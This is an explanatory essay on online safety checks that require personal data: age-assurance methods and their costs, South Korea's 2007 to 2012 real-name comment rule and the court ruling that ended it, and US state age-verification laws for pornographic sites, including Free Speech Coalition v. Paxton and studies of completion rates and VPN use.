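# When safety checks demand sensitive personal data from the people they protect

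## What a safety check asks for, and what it can cost

A safety check on an online service requires people to prove something about themselves before the operator lets them in or acts on their request. Operators use these checks to keep children off pornographic sites, to confirm that a person who wants an intimate image removed is the person in it, and to decide who may use the most capable AI models. The proof is often a passport, a driving licence or a face scan. Age checks have spread quickly because legislatures now require them. Germany has required them for some adult material since 2002, Britain requires them under its Online Safety Act of 2023, and Australia has barred under-16s from social media since December 2025 (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*).

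McLaughlin (2026), in *The ‘papers, please’ era of the internet will decimate your privacy*, an essay for an American free-speech group, imagines an adult football fan who logs on to celebrate a last-second World Cup goal. The platform's software wrongly guesses that the fan is under 16, so the fan must send a face image or an identity document to an outside company, without knowing where the company is based or what it does with the pictures. The fan reluctantly photographs a passport. McLaughlin then imagines the same check for a post about addiction, abuse or an embarrassing illness. Reddit already uses a similar process. It estimates ages from posts, comments and subscriptions, and sends users who seem too young to an outside provider to verify their age.

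The fan has broken no rule, but the operator still needs the passport because it cannot know in advance which users are children. The check also has to be compulsory. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that if users who refused to cooperate kept full access, a child could get in by uploading an unreadable photograph. The operator therefore has to shut everyone out until they prove their age, and so collects data from all its users to stop a few.

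### Proving who you are and proving one fact

A passport proves its holder's identity as well as their age, but the operator of an age check only has to know whether the person is above or below a set age. Rescorla and colleagues judge the privacy of every method against the least revealing check possible, in which the service learns only that the user is in the permitted range and nobody else learns anything.

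They compare online checks to showing a driving licence at a shop that sells alcohol. A clerk who glances at the licence sees the name and address but could not practically write them down for every customer. If the clerk scans it, the shop has a record, and the customer cannot find out how long the shop keeps it or who else reads it. Most online checks are like the scan. Users rely on the company's promises about what it will do with their data, although a different design could have prevented the company from having the data at all. The best-known attempt at such a design is anonymous credentials, which are signed digital statements, such as "over 18", that do not reveal who the holder is.

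Some checks do need to identify the person. Know-your-customer checks, which began in banking, exist to establish who the customer is. A bank has to know whose money it holds, so proof that a customer is over 18 isn't enough.

### What each method collects, and who receives it

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Most commonly, the service hires an outside verification vendor, such as Yoti or Persona. The service sends the user's browser to the vendor's site, where the vendor examines the evidence and returns a yes or a no. The vendor then knows what evidence the user gave and which service the user wanted, and the service knows what the user went on to read. A transaction number links the two records, and according to Rescorla and colleagues, only company policy and law stop the firms from combining them. The user cannot see whether the firms have done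 so.

The simplest method is declaration, where users tick a box or type their birth date. It collects the least personal data and shuts out no honest adult, but it stops hardly any child who is willing to lie. Research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that two-fifths of children aged 8 to 12 with social media accounts were registered as 16 or older.

Age inference means guessing a user's age from behaviour or account data that the service already holds, such as searches, viewing history or the date the account was opened. (Rescorla and colleagues use the term differently, for records tied to a person's identity.) The user provides no new data, and the service doesn't need a vendor. But the method gives the service a reason to keep behavioural histories it might otherwise delete, and it doesn't work for new users who have no history. Its accuracy is hard to assess because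 there is little independent research on it.

Age estimation guesses a person's age from a physical feature, usually the face in a photograph. Yoti's web version captures the image in the browser and uploads it to Yoti's servers. The photo has no name attached, but commercial face-search tools can often find one. The larger problem is that faces change too gradually for the estimate to reliably separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. In Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, Yoti's system with the threshold set at 18 would have admitted a quarter of 17-year-olds and turned away more than half of 18-year-olds. Operators therefore add a buffer. They might pass only people who look 25 or older and ask everyone else, including a 20-year-old who looks 20, for better evidence.

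The next method is usually age verification, which relies on a record or a document. With records held by banks, phone companies and others, the user doesn't have to photograph anything, but each record involves another company in the transaction. The table follows Rescorla and colleagues' account.

| Record | What the parties learn | Who cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The checker learns which bank the user has; the bank learns that its customer is proving an age, and to whom | The 4.2% of US households with no account in 2023, among others |
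| Mobile number | The checker learns the number; the phone company learns that its customer is proving an age | Most people outside Britain, where phone companies may hold no age records |
| Credit card | The checker learns the card number and usually the postcode; the card companies learn of the request | Roughly a third of British adults, who have no credit card |
| Email address, matched against commercial records | The vendor learns the address and may store the result beside it | At least 10% of adults in every age and sex group, in one vendor's own test of 102,460 addresses |

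Checking an identity document against a selfie collects the most data. The user photographs a passport or licence and then their own face. Software checks whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces match, and often adds a liveness check, which tests that the face is a live person's and not a picture held up to the camera. The vendor gets a name, an exact birth date and a current portrait. American licences add a home address, and Californian ones also give height, weight, eye colour and organ donor status. The portrait makes it harder for the user to deny later that they visited the site.

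About 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence, and people aged 18 to 29 are over-represented among them. This age group is also the most likely to be asked for documents after a face estimate. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users choose among methods from the start, because a fixed sequence can force a face scan on someone who would have preferred to use a bank.

### Who does not get through

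Three of the four costs of a check show up as lawful users who are missing from the service afterwards.

Deterrence occurs when people who could pass a check decide not to try. In a British poll, fewer than 15% of adults said they would be likely to offer any proof of age to reach a pornographic site. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but some adult sites have also reported completion rates below 10%. How much this matters depends on what the check restricts. An adult who gives up on a pornographic site loses some entertainment, but one who gives up on a forum about addiction may lose the only place where they were willing to ask for help.

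Exclusion happens when people want to pass a check but cannot. Some have no document, and others are entitled to pass but are wrongly turned away, which is called a false rejection. In *When No ID Means No Internet*, York and Lalwani (2026) complain that the usual talk of trading a little privacy for child safety leaves these people out. They were writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against age-verification mandates. Offering a second method helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest, because the same people tend to fail both. For example, a woman who covers her face for religious reasons may be unable to use either face estimation or a photo document with a selfie.

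Substitution happens when users move to a service that makes no check. That service may have weaker moderation than the one they left. Users can also avoid a check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another place so that they appear to be somewhere without the rule. Much of the VPN use that follows age-check laws probably comes from adults who could pass the check but would rather not take it.

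An example with invented numbers shows how the losses combine. A service has 1,000,000 lawful users when its operator introduces a check. The completion rate, the share of people facing the check who finish it, is 25%, so 250,000 finish. The check falsely rejects 5% of them, or 12,500 people, leaving 237,500 admitted. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its check passes 95% of the lawful users who complete it, even though 762,500 lose access.

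Better software would barely change this. Halving the false rejections would admit another 6,250 people, while raising completion from 25% to 30% would admit another 47,500. The operator's logs give little information about why the other 750,000 left. Some disliked the request, some had no passport and never started, and some moved to another site within a minute. A count of false rejections understates exclusion because it covers only people who got far enough for the check to reject them.

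### What happens to the data of those who do

The fourth harm is exposure, which affects people who complied with the check. It happens when their data reaches someone who should not have it, through a breach or misuse by the company that holds it. Misuse can be legal. The privacy policy of Incode, a verification vendor, lets the company disclose personal data to law enforcement whenever the law permits it, even if the law doesn't require it.

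In late August 2026 a criminal service called Nexus began selling scans of what it said were more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The sellers gave away the licence of the security journalist Brian Krebs as a free sample. In *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, Krebs (2026) describes testing the sellers' claim by searching for friends and relatives, with their permission. He found nine, all of whom had been travelling on or near the dates stamped on their images. Several had shown their licences at a car-rental desk, and another man's date matched a trip on which a cannabis shop had scanned his. The evidence pointed to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for other businesses. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company then confirmed that an intruder may have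 copied customer information from its cloud storage, but did not say how many people the breach affected. Most of the people affected had only rented a car or bought something, and few can have known that IDScan existed.

How much a thief can take depends first on the retention period, which is how long a company keeps the data from a check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor runs 10,000 checks a day. If it deletes each record after 7 days, it holds 70,000 records at any moment, the most a thief could steal in one breach. If it keeps them for three years, it holds 10,950,000.

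Short retention protects less well against an intruder who stays. The sellers on Nexus boasted of copying new data continuously for over a year, and Krebs saw the number of licences on offer rise by nearly 400,000 in a single day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance* reports that Sumsub, another verification vendor, discovered a breach only 18 months after the attackers first got in. An intruder who copied every new record from the invented vendor for 18 months would have taken about 5.5 million, even if the vendor deleted every file on the seventh day. Deletion limits the loss from a single theft, but a continuing theft has to be detected before it can be stopped. Keeping the data on the user's phone protects it from both kinds of theft.

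Laws often require a check but leave details like these to a regulator or a state attorney general. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Rules* (2026) is a guide for the officials who write the rules.

### What the costs buy

The benefit of a check is the harm it prevents, such as a child coming across violent pornography or an impostor getting hold of someone else's pictures. Prevented harm is harder to count than the costs, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the check. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, which draws mainly on the first six months of Britain's child-protection duties, offers early findings but no final conclusions about effectiveness.

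Two things reduce the benefit of a check even when it works as designed. First, a teenager who moves to an unchecked site or turns on a VPN can see the same material. In a 2021 survey, 46% of British 16- and 17-year-olds had already used a VPN or the anonymity browser Tor. Second, Lueks and colleagues stress that blocking harms the young people it is meant to help, because they also use social media to find information and talk to each other.

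Lueks and colleagues weigh effectiveness against side effects. They describe a European Commission guideline that requires providers to choose the least intrusive method when several work about equally well. A document check is therefore justified only if it stops more children than a tick box and also more than a bank confirmation or a face-based age estimate that stays on the phone. The improvement over those alternatives must be large enough to outweigh the additional people it deters or excludes and the additional personal data it exposes.

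That weighing also depends on whether the people who hand over the data are the ones being protected. An age check on a pornographic site collects data from adults to protect children. The adults gain nothing from finishing it, which partly explains why so many do not. A victim of image abuse who has to send a photograph of herself to get a picture taken down is both the person being checked and the person the check should protect. She has a strong reason to finish, so a high completion rate would be weak evidence that the demand was reasonable. If the company then leaks her file, it harms someone who came to it because strangers already had her picture.

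## South Korea's real-name rule for online comments, 2007 to 2012

From July 2007 until the Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule in August 2012, anyone who wanted to comment on a large South Korean website first had to prove who they were. Researchers measured how comments changed, and hackers broke into two of the country's most popular sites while the rule was in force. The Korean case therefore offers evidence on both the benefit and the harms of an identity check.

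### The abuse and the government's remedy

In 2005 a passenger on a South Korean subway train refused to clean up after her dog. A witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking about her parents and relatives. Cho and Kim (2012) cite her case in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* as an example of the harassment of the period. Her troubles began when strangers learned her identity, and the legislature responded to such cases by requiring websites to record their commenters' identities.

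Legislators had already required identity checks on election forums, after rumours and defamation were widespread in the 2002 presidential campaign. In January 2007 they extended the checks to ordinary comment boards. They expected people to write more carefully if they knew that the authorities could trace them, and they wanted victims who sued or pressed charges to be able to name the person responsible. Seo Byung-jo, a senior official at the information ministry, said that violations of users' rights had passed the level society could tolerate, according to *Limited Identity Verification Takes Full Effect* (2007), a report in a Korean trade magazine. He wanted internet companies to take more responsibility for what they hosted, and users for what they wrote.

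The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, later defended the rule in court on narrower grounds. It argued that users could still post under a nickname, so the public never saw their real names. The check applied only to people who chose to post on an open board, where the Commission saw no privacy to protect. The Commission also argued that the check was meant to verify identity, not to collect personal data.

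The same amendments gave victims a remedy that required no identity check. A person defamed by a post could ask the site to block it for up to 30 days, and a new panel mediated defamation disputes.

### Who had to check, and who kept the data

The rule began on 27 July 2007 with 1,150 public bodies and 35 companies, including the portals Naver, Daum and Nate and the main newspaper sites. At first it covered portals and video or picture-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of service, and the number of websites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator treated blogs, personal homepages and social networks as private spaces and left them out.

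According to the Constitutional Court of Korea (2012), in *Confirmation of Unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, most sites verified users through credit-rating agencies, which checked a user's name against a mobile phone number, a credit card number or a resident registration number, the national identification number of Korean citizens. Sites could also verify people face to face, by fax or through a government-approved digital certificate, but these methods were cumbersome and seldom used.

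The agency did the matching, but the website had to store the verification data for as long as a post stayed up and for six months afterwards. If a user never deleted a comment, the site had to keep the record indefinitely. A site that defied an order to run the checks faced a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $30,000 at the time.

### Whether the comments improved

In October 2007, less than three months after the rule took effect, the ministry announced that malicious comments made up a smaller share of the total and that the rule had not discouraged people from posting. Han and Kim (2011) recount this in *The Internet Real-Name System and the Choice of Detours*, a Korean survey study, and note that academic work did not support the claim about posting. The regulator's own later figures, cited by Global Voices (2012) in *Internet "Real Name" Law Violates the Constitution*, were also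 less favorable. Malicious comments accounted for 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and only 0.9 percentage points less in 2008. The rule started halfway through 2007, so the first figure may already include some of its effect. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without the rule.

Cho and Kim tried to make the missing comparison. They collected about two million posts from the political board of a leading portal, where people used nicknames, and more from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted the posts containing any of 34 common swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect. As a check, they repeated the count for the summer of 2006.

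| Board and year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Portal board with nicknames, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Same board, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper forum with real names, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Same forum, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal board, the share of posts containing swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points over the same weeks of 2006. If 2007 would otherwise have gone like 2006, which is a large assumption for a political board, the rule removed swearing from about two posts in every hundred. On the smaller newspaper forum, the share fell by 1.71 points in 2006, a year before the rule existed, so a change of this size can happen without a change in the law.

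The longer, six-month comparison is harder to interpret because the volume of posts on the portal board more than doubled, which Cho and Kim attribute to political controversies. The share of posts with swear words fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, but their number rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month.

Researchers also followed individual nicknames. Of the 199 that had sworn in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after it. The figure for 2006 was 30%. People who swore may have sworn less often, but the prospect of the police knowing their names did not make them stop. The measure also misses insults that don't use the listed words.

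Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of the Bulletin-Board Real-Name System*, found a more limited improvement on a well-known community portal. Slander and swearing declined only in replies to abusive posts, not in other replies or in the posts that started discussions. The rule may have discouraged people from retaliating without stopping those who started the abuse.

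They also found fewer posts, replies and participants, and more users deleting what they had written. There were fewer frequent posters and more occasional ones, and the occasional posters swore more. Cho and Kim object that this study used a small sample and covered only ten days on either side of the change. On the portal board Cho and Kim studied, the number of posts fell by about a tenth in the first 60 days and the number of participants hardly changed. But only 31% of the nicknames active in the month before the rule posted again in the month after it, compared with 37% a year earlier. Some regular users seem to have left, and newcomers replaced them.

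The least favourable result for the rule comes from its last months. By the general election of April 2012, the government had announced that it would abolish the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking identity. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two-week campaign. On the five sites that still checked identity, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the other 21. A gap of about six points remained after they matched commenters by how much they wrote and whether they used a social media account.

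Commenters whose identity the site had on file were no more restrained than the others, which makes a strong deterrent effect hard to believe. The result does not show that identity checks cause swearing, because the sites decided for themselves whether to keep the check, and those that kept it may have had readers who already swore more. Just 71 people wrote nearly half the comments on those sites.

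Cho and Kwon found swearing in 10.7% of comments from people who logged in through a social network, where other readers could click through to their profiles, and in 17.0% of other comments. They suggest that commenters care more about what their acquaintances see than about whether an official could trace them. The difference may also arise because politer people are more willing to comment under their own profile.

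### Ways round the rule

In 2009, Google refused to run the identity checks on YouTube. Instead, it switched off uploads and comments for users whose country setting was South Korea, and users who wanted them back changed the setting. Others moved their email and blogs to foreign services, a protest that Koreans called "cyber asylum". Han and Kim judge that few people moved. Leaving a Korean portal meant giving up a familiar site in their own language and the reputation they had built there.

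Korean websites could avoid the rule more easily by taking comments through social network accounts. The regulator added the technology news site Bloter.net to its list of covered websites in April 2010. Bloter closed its comment board, then brought comments back three months later through accounts on Facebook and similar services. The regulator had classed social networks as private, so the rule did not apply to these comments. By March 2011 about 110 organisations had copied the arrangement, and the regulator said it would hold off applying the rule to them. Han and Kim see this as the reason the number of covered websites fell from 167 in 2010 to 146 in 2011. Enforcing the rule on such comments would have meant enforcing it on Facebook and Twitter, which were unlikely to set up an identity check for one country.

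### The breach at Nate and Cyworld

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. The Korea Times (2011) reported that they took names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, along with resident registration numbers and passwords, both encrypted. The two services had 35 million users between them. Officials soon put the number of people affected at about 35 million, the Associated Press (2011) reported, in a country of some 50 million. The regulator called it South Korea's largest data breach.

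Cooper's law-firm blog post, *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, argued that the real-name law made the breach worse. That is probably true for some of the victims, but the rule does not explain the whole loss. Most large Korean sites had asked for resident numbers at sign-up before 2007, according to Cho and Kim, and existing members who had given theirs did not have to do anything more when the law took effect. Naver, Daum and other portals also asked new members for a home address, phone numbers and sometimes an occupation (Global Voices, 2010), none of which the rule required. Cyworld was also not among the 35 companies on the 2007 list.

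SK Communications would therefore probably have held most of the stolen data anyway. The rule turned a commercial habit into a legal duty whenever someone commented on a covered board. A portal that wanted to delete proof of its commenters' identities could not lawfully have done so while their posts were still online. It is unknown how many of the 35 million had ever posted a comment.

The breach weakened political support for the rule more than the research had. Within weeks, the government was planning to scrap the system (Index on Censorship, 2011, *South Korea plans to scrap real name system*). The Constitutional Court ruled on the system before the repeal was complete.

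### The ruling of August 2012

The case began before the breach, after three people tried and failed to post anonymously on YouTube and two news sites around the turn of 2010. Media Today, a news site, joined them, complaining that the inconvenience of the check had driven away commenters and reduced its income. On 23 August 2012 the judges unanimously found the rule unconstitutional for private websites.

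The Constitutional Court accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim and that an identity check was a suitable way to pursue it. It struck down the rule because the state had less intrusive means available. Investigators could usually trace an abusive poster through an IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. A poster could avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but could also get around the identity check by entering someone else's name and resident number. Victims could have a post blocked under a procedure available from 2007, and criminal and civil law already covered libel. The Court also objected that the data could be stored indefinitely and that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

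The Court noted that the regulator's own research showed no significant drop in defamatory or insulting posts. Cho and Kim's figures are more favourable to the rule, but they would not have saved it, because the argument about less intrusive means holds even if the check had some effect. The Court added that Korean users could go to foreign sites, which left domestic companies with a burden their foreign competitors did not have. The rule was so out of step with the rest of the world that it was easy to avoid, and its public benefit risked becoming "an empty slogan".

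The judges gave most weight to anonymous speech. They reasoned that anonymity lets people without power criticise the government or the majority view, and that online it weakens the advantages of class, age and status. Users who were unsure what the law prohibited, and who had to give their name and resident number before posting, would often say nothing. Foreigners and overseas Koreans had no resident number, so the most common form of check kept them from posting at all.

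The Court held that compulsory storage of personal data increased the risk of leaks and misuse. It also worried that the police could ask websites for the records and use them for purposes unrelated to the original one.

### The checks that remained

No new general check replaced the rule on private sites, where victims went back to relying on blocking requests and the courts. Other identity checks remained after the ruling. News sites still had to verify people who posted about parties or candidates during election campaigns. The Court upheld that requirement in 2015, then reversed itself in January 2021 in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). Boards run by public bodies also kept their checks, which the Court upheld by five votes to four, according to Choi in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.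 Phone companies must by law verify each subscriber's real name, according to a case summary on LegalEngine, so a mobile number can lead back to a person even if a website never asks for a name.

Most of the public continued to support real names for online comments. After a celebrity's death in 2019, which many people blamed on abusive comments, a poll found 69.5% in favour and 24% against. Shin (2021) reported in *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system* that 80% of 1,000 adults surveyed in November 2020 were in favour. Son and Jeong (2019) debated the question in print in *Internet Real-Name System*. Jeong Wan, a law professor, thought that a new rule could avoid using resident numbers, since most Facebook users gave their real names without submitting one. He also thought it kinder to discourage libel beforehand than to let people write freely and prosecute them later. Son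 Jiwon, a lawyer for the digital-rights group Open Net, answered that the main portals already voluntarily verified their members indirectly at sign-up, and that the abuse had continued there anyway.

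## Age checks on pornographic sites in US states

Louisiana was the first US state to require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages with something stronger than a tick box, under a law that took effect on 1 January 2023. By the end of 2025, 24 more states had similar laws in force, and the 25 together hold over 40% of the country's population. Like South Korea's real-name rule, these laws require a check before adults can see material that they may lawfully see.

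### What the laws require

Most of the laws apply to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is "harmful to minors", meaning sexual material that adults have a right to see but that lacks serious value for people under 18. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) compares the 25 statutes and finds some lower thresholds. Tennessee's is a tenth, and South Dakota and Wyoming cover any site that publishes such material in the regular course of business. Most states exempt news organisations, internet providers and search engines. A social network that carries some pornography usually falls below the threshold.

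In Texas the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each day that a site breaks the law, and up to $250,000 more if a minor sees the material. Twenty-one of the other states let private individuals sue.

*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) sorts the laws by the proof they accept. Sixteen states name a physical government ID and 13 name a digital one. Eighteen accept commercial systems that look people up in databases or in transactional data, meaning records of their past dealings with businesses or public bodies. Many laws also allow any "commercially reasonable" method without setting a standard of accuracy, so a site that estimates ages from faces can't be sure a court would accept the result.

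Supporters point to ways to prove age that reveal less than a photo of a licence. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2025), a conservative research institute in Washington, recommends credit cards, confirmation by a phone company, and Louisiana's state digital ID, which it describes as completely anonymous.

Liu and Scheffler count 18 states that forbid an age checker to retain personal data after the check and five that forbid it at any time. Virginia has no privacy requirement. Tennessee requires checkers to keep seven years of "anonymized" records of past checks.

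Aylo, the Canadian company that runs Pornhub, the world's most visited pornographic site, mostly chose not to check visitors' ages. According to *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), it instead blocked all visitors from 23 of the 25 states, usually within a few days of the law taking effect. In Texas it waited until March 2024, two and a half weeks after the attorney general sued. The exceptions are Louisiana, where an outside company checks the ages of Pornhub's visitors, and Ohio, where Aylo argues that the law's wording does not apply to it. An adult in Indiana therefore cannot lawfully reach Pornhub, even with proof of age.

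The next two largest pornographic sites, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and stayed open without checking ages. Brown and colleagues suggest that their owner relied on the difficulty of suing a foreign company, while Aylo was too prominent to take the same risk.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the pornography industry, sued to stop the Texas law before it took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The dispute became about how strictly judges should review such a law.

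American courts use three standards to decide whether a law is constitutional. Under strict scrutiny, which normally applies when a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies when a law burdens speech only incidentally, the state must have an important aim and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review requires only that judges can conceive of a reason for the law. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the Texas law, partly because filtering software on children's devices would burden adults less. An appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block.

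On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Both sides accepted that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for children, even if adults have a right to see it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as requiring proof of age, which Texas already does for alcohol, tattoos, handgun licences and marriage. He concluded that adults have no right to see the material without first proving their age, so any burden on them is incidental. He added that strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, would endanger the age checks that shops have made for decades.

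The Court had applied strict scrutiny to two earlier federal laws on sexual material online. In 2004 it kept one of them blocked because the government had not shown that filtering software would protect children less well. Thomas wrote that those laws were different because they banned speech to adults, and a publisher that checked ages could use the check only as a defence in court.

Finally, the Court had to decide whether the Texas law was "adequately tailored" to its purpose. A law meets this standard if the state would achieve its aim less effectively without it and the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Thomas found that the Texas law met the standard because government IDs and transactional data were established methods that pornographic sites and other industries already used. The challengers objected that filters would work better and that children could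 find the same material on sites the law did not cover. Thomas answered that intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to use the least restrictive method or cover every source. South Korea's Constitutional Court had struck down the real-name rule because the state had less intrusive means available, but Texas did not have to rule such means out.

Writing for the three dissenting justices in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton, Attorney General of Texas*, Kagan (2025) agreed that the material can do children great harm and that they have no right to it. She objected that the law covers speech protected for adults, impedes their access to it, and does so because of its content (quoted in SCOTUSblog). She would have applied strict scrutiny, although she thought the law "might well pass" it (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*).

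If she was right about that, the law would have survived either way, but under strict scrutiny Texas would have had to compare photographed licences with less intrusive proofs of age and explain why those would not be enough. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* makes a related criticism, questioning why a burden on speech should face an easier test than a ban.

Thomas also assumed that proving one's age is a "modest burden" and that websites and their vendors have "every incentive" to assure users of their privacy. According to Minocha and colleagues, the justices took their technical information from briefs filed by the verification vendor Yoti and the vendors' trade association.

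Liu and Scheffler, who accept the ruling and take no side on the laws, tried to turn "adequately tailored" into something engineers could assess. They rate a check on how reliably it detects minors, how well it protects data, and how convenient it is for businesses and for customers. Their example is Tennessee, which requires, besides the seven-year records, a live photograph that matches the visitor's ID and a new check every 60 minutes. Both rules make it harder for a child to use a computer on which a parent has already passed. The hourly check also means that an adult who stays on a site for three hours has to prove their age three times. A state can always claim that another requirement would detect a few more minors, so the limit has to come from the burden on adults, and judging that burden requires knowing how many adults each requirement turns away.

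### How many adults finish each kind of check

In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton recruited 1,635 American adults for what appeared to be a study of R-rated romantic films. In the United States, an R rating restricts admission for under-17s. Participants were then told that a company called AgeGuardian had to verify their age before they could watch any clips. The researchers had invented AgeGuardian, which gave each person one of seven checks at random. It appeared to upload an image of their licence or face, but no image left the participant's device. The researchers logged clicks and times and counted how many people finished.

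| Check | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Tick box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from the face | 51% |
| Government ID, with no promise about the data | 23% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
| Government ID, with that promise and another to delete identifying information afterwards | 27% |
| Government ID with a liveness check | 18% |

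Since nearly everyone who saw the tick box went through, few people can have left because the films did not interest them. People were randomly assigned to the checks, so the request for ID itself caused the gap of more than 70 percentage points between the tick box and the ID check.

The differences in completion among the three versions of the ID check without a liveness test were not statistically significant. With about 230 people in each group, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly eight percentage points, so the fullest promise could have raised completion by as much as 12 points or lowered it slightly. Even with a 12-point rise, far fewer people would complete the ID check than the email check. *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification*, by Cranor, Lin and colleagues, reports that about half of those who completed a check with a promise felt more comfortable because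 of it. Among those who did not complete the check, 56% to 76% said the promise made no difference to their comfort.

People who felt uneasy mostly distrusted AgeGuardian or verification companies in general. One feared what criminals could do with an ID photo now that AI can produce convincing fakes. Another said that only an attorney could understand the terms on whether the company kept the photo. They could not check the promise, which may be why it had so little effect.

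The percentages would not apply exactly to a pornographic site. No participant had heard of AgeGuardian, and a well-known vendor or a state agency might do better. People who gave up lost only some film clips, while someone with a paid account would have more reason to persist. Other features probably made the completion rates too high. The mock check never rejected anyone, but real face estimates turn away many young adults. People may also be more willing to attach their licence to a romantic film than to pornography, and the majority in *Paxton* said that the Texas law could not conceivably cover an R-rated film. Each participant saw only one method, whereas a real site may offer a choice, and 84% of participants came through adverts on Reddit. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual percentages. The low figures for ID are plausible, given that some adult sites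 have reported rates below 10%.

The results also show that polls are a poor guide to the burden of these laws. In a 2023 poll that Brown and colleagues cite, 83% of registered voters supported a national age-check requirement for adult sites. Lueks and colleagues cite another survey from that year in which two-thirds of Americans were not comfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company. They conclude that many adults endorse age checks for other people but object to completing one themselves. An email check that 86% of adults finish burdens far fewer of them than an ID check that 23% finish, but it is also a weaker barrier because a child can type a parent's address.

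### Where users went when sites closed

Brown and colleagues measured how many adults went elsewhere rather than complete a check. They used records from Comscore, a company that pays volunteers to install software that logs the websites they visit. The panel contained about 550,000 phones and computers between 2022 and 2024. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's registered location, regardless of its internet connection, so a Texan's visit through a VPN still counts as Texan.

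The economists compared the change in weekly minutes on adult sites after Pornhub closed in a state (or, in Louisiana, after the law took effect) with the change over the same weeks in states where it had not closed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to all the states, such as seasonal ones. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did in the 16 weeks before the closures. Before the closures, devices averaged 1.40 minutes a week on Pornhub, a low figure because two-thirds of them never visited an adult site. One to two months after a closure, the average had fallen by 0.76 minutes, or 54%, relative to the other states.

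Brown and colleagues break down every 100 hours of viewing on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions. About 50 hours were already on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on restricted sites, which they attribute to VPN use, 10 moved from restricted to unrestricted sites, and viewing fell by the remaining 10. Total time on adult sites fell by 15% or less in every group of users they examined.

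The VPN estimate is less secure than the others because Comscore does not record whether a VPN is running. Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained on restricted sites as VPN use. Their figures imply that restricted sites other than Pornhub lost only about 22% of their time, and more than half of the 30 hours were on those sites. Some of them admit adults who pass a check, and others may have introduced restrictions later than Pornhub did. Pornhub accounted for 59% of time on restricted sites, although the economists call this the "vast majority" and therefore expect lawful visits to be negligible. The figure for Pornhub alone is better evidence of evasion, because the site offered no age check outside Louisiana and 46% of the time spent on it continued.

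The panel also does not record private browsing, which people often use for pornography. Computers make up 87% of the panel's devices, while Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. Because Pornhub blocked whole states, the study mostly measures what people do when a site shuts them out, and much less what they do when a site asks for a licence.

Every panel member was an adult, so the 10 lost hours come from people the laws were not meant to stop. In the terms of *Paxton*, those hours are part of the burden on protected speech. The panel data cannot directly show whether children watched less.

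Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reached similar conclusions from Google searches. They compared each state that had passed a law with a weighted average of states that had not, chosen to resemble it before the law. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than in the comparison states, close to the 54% fall in time spent on Pornhub. Searches for its largest non-compliant rival were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher.

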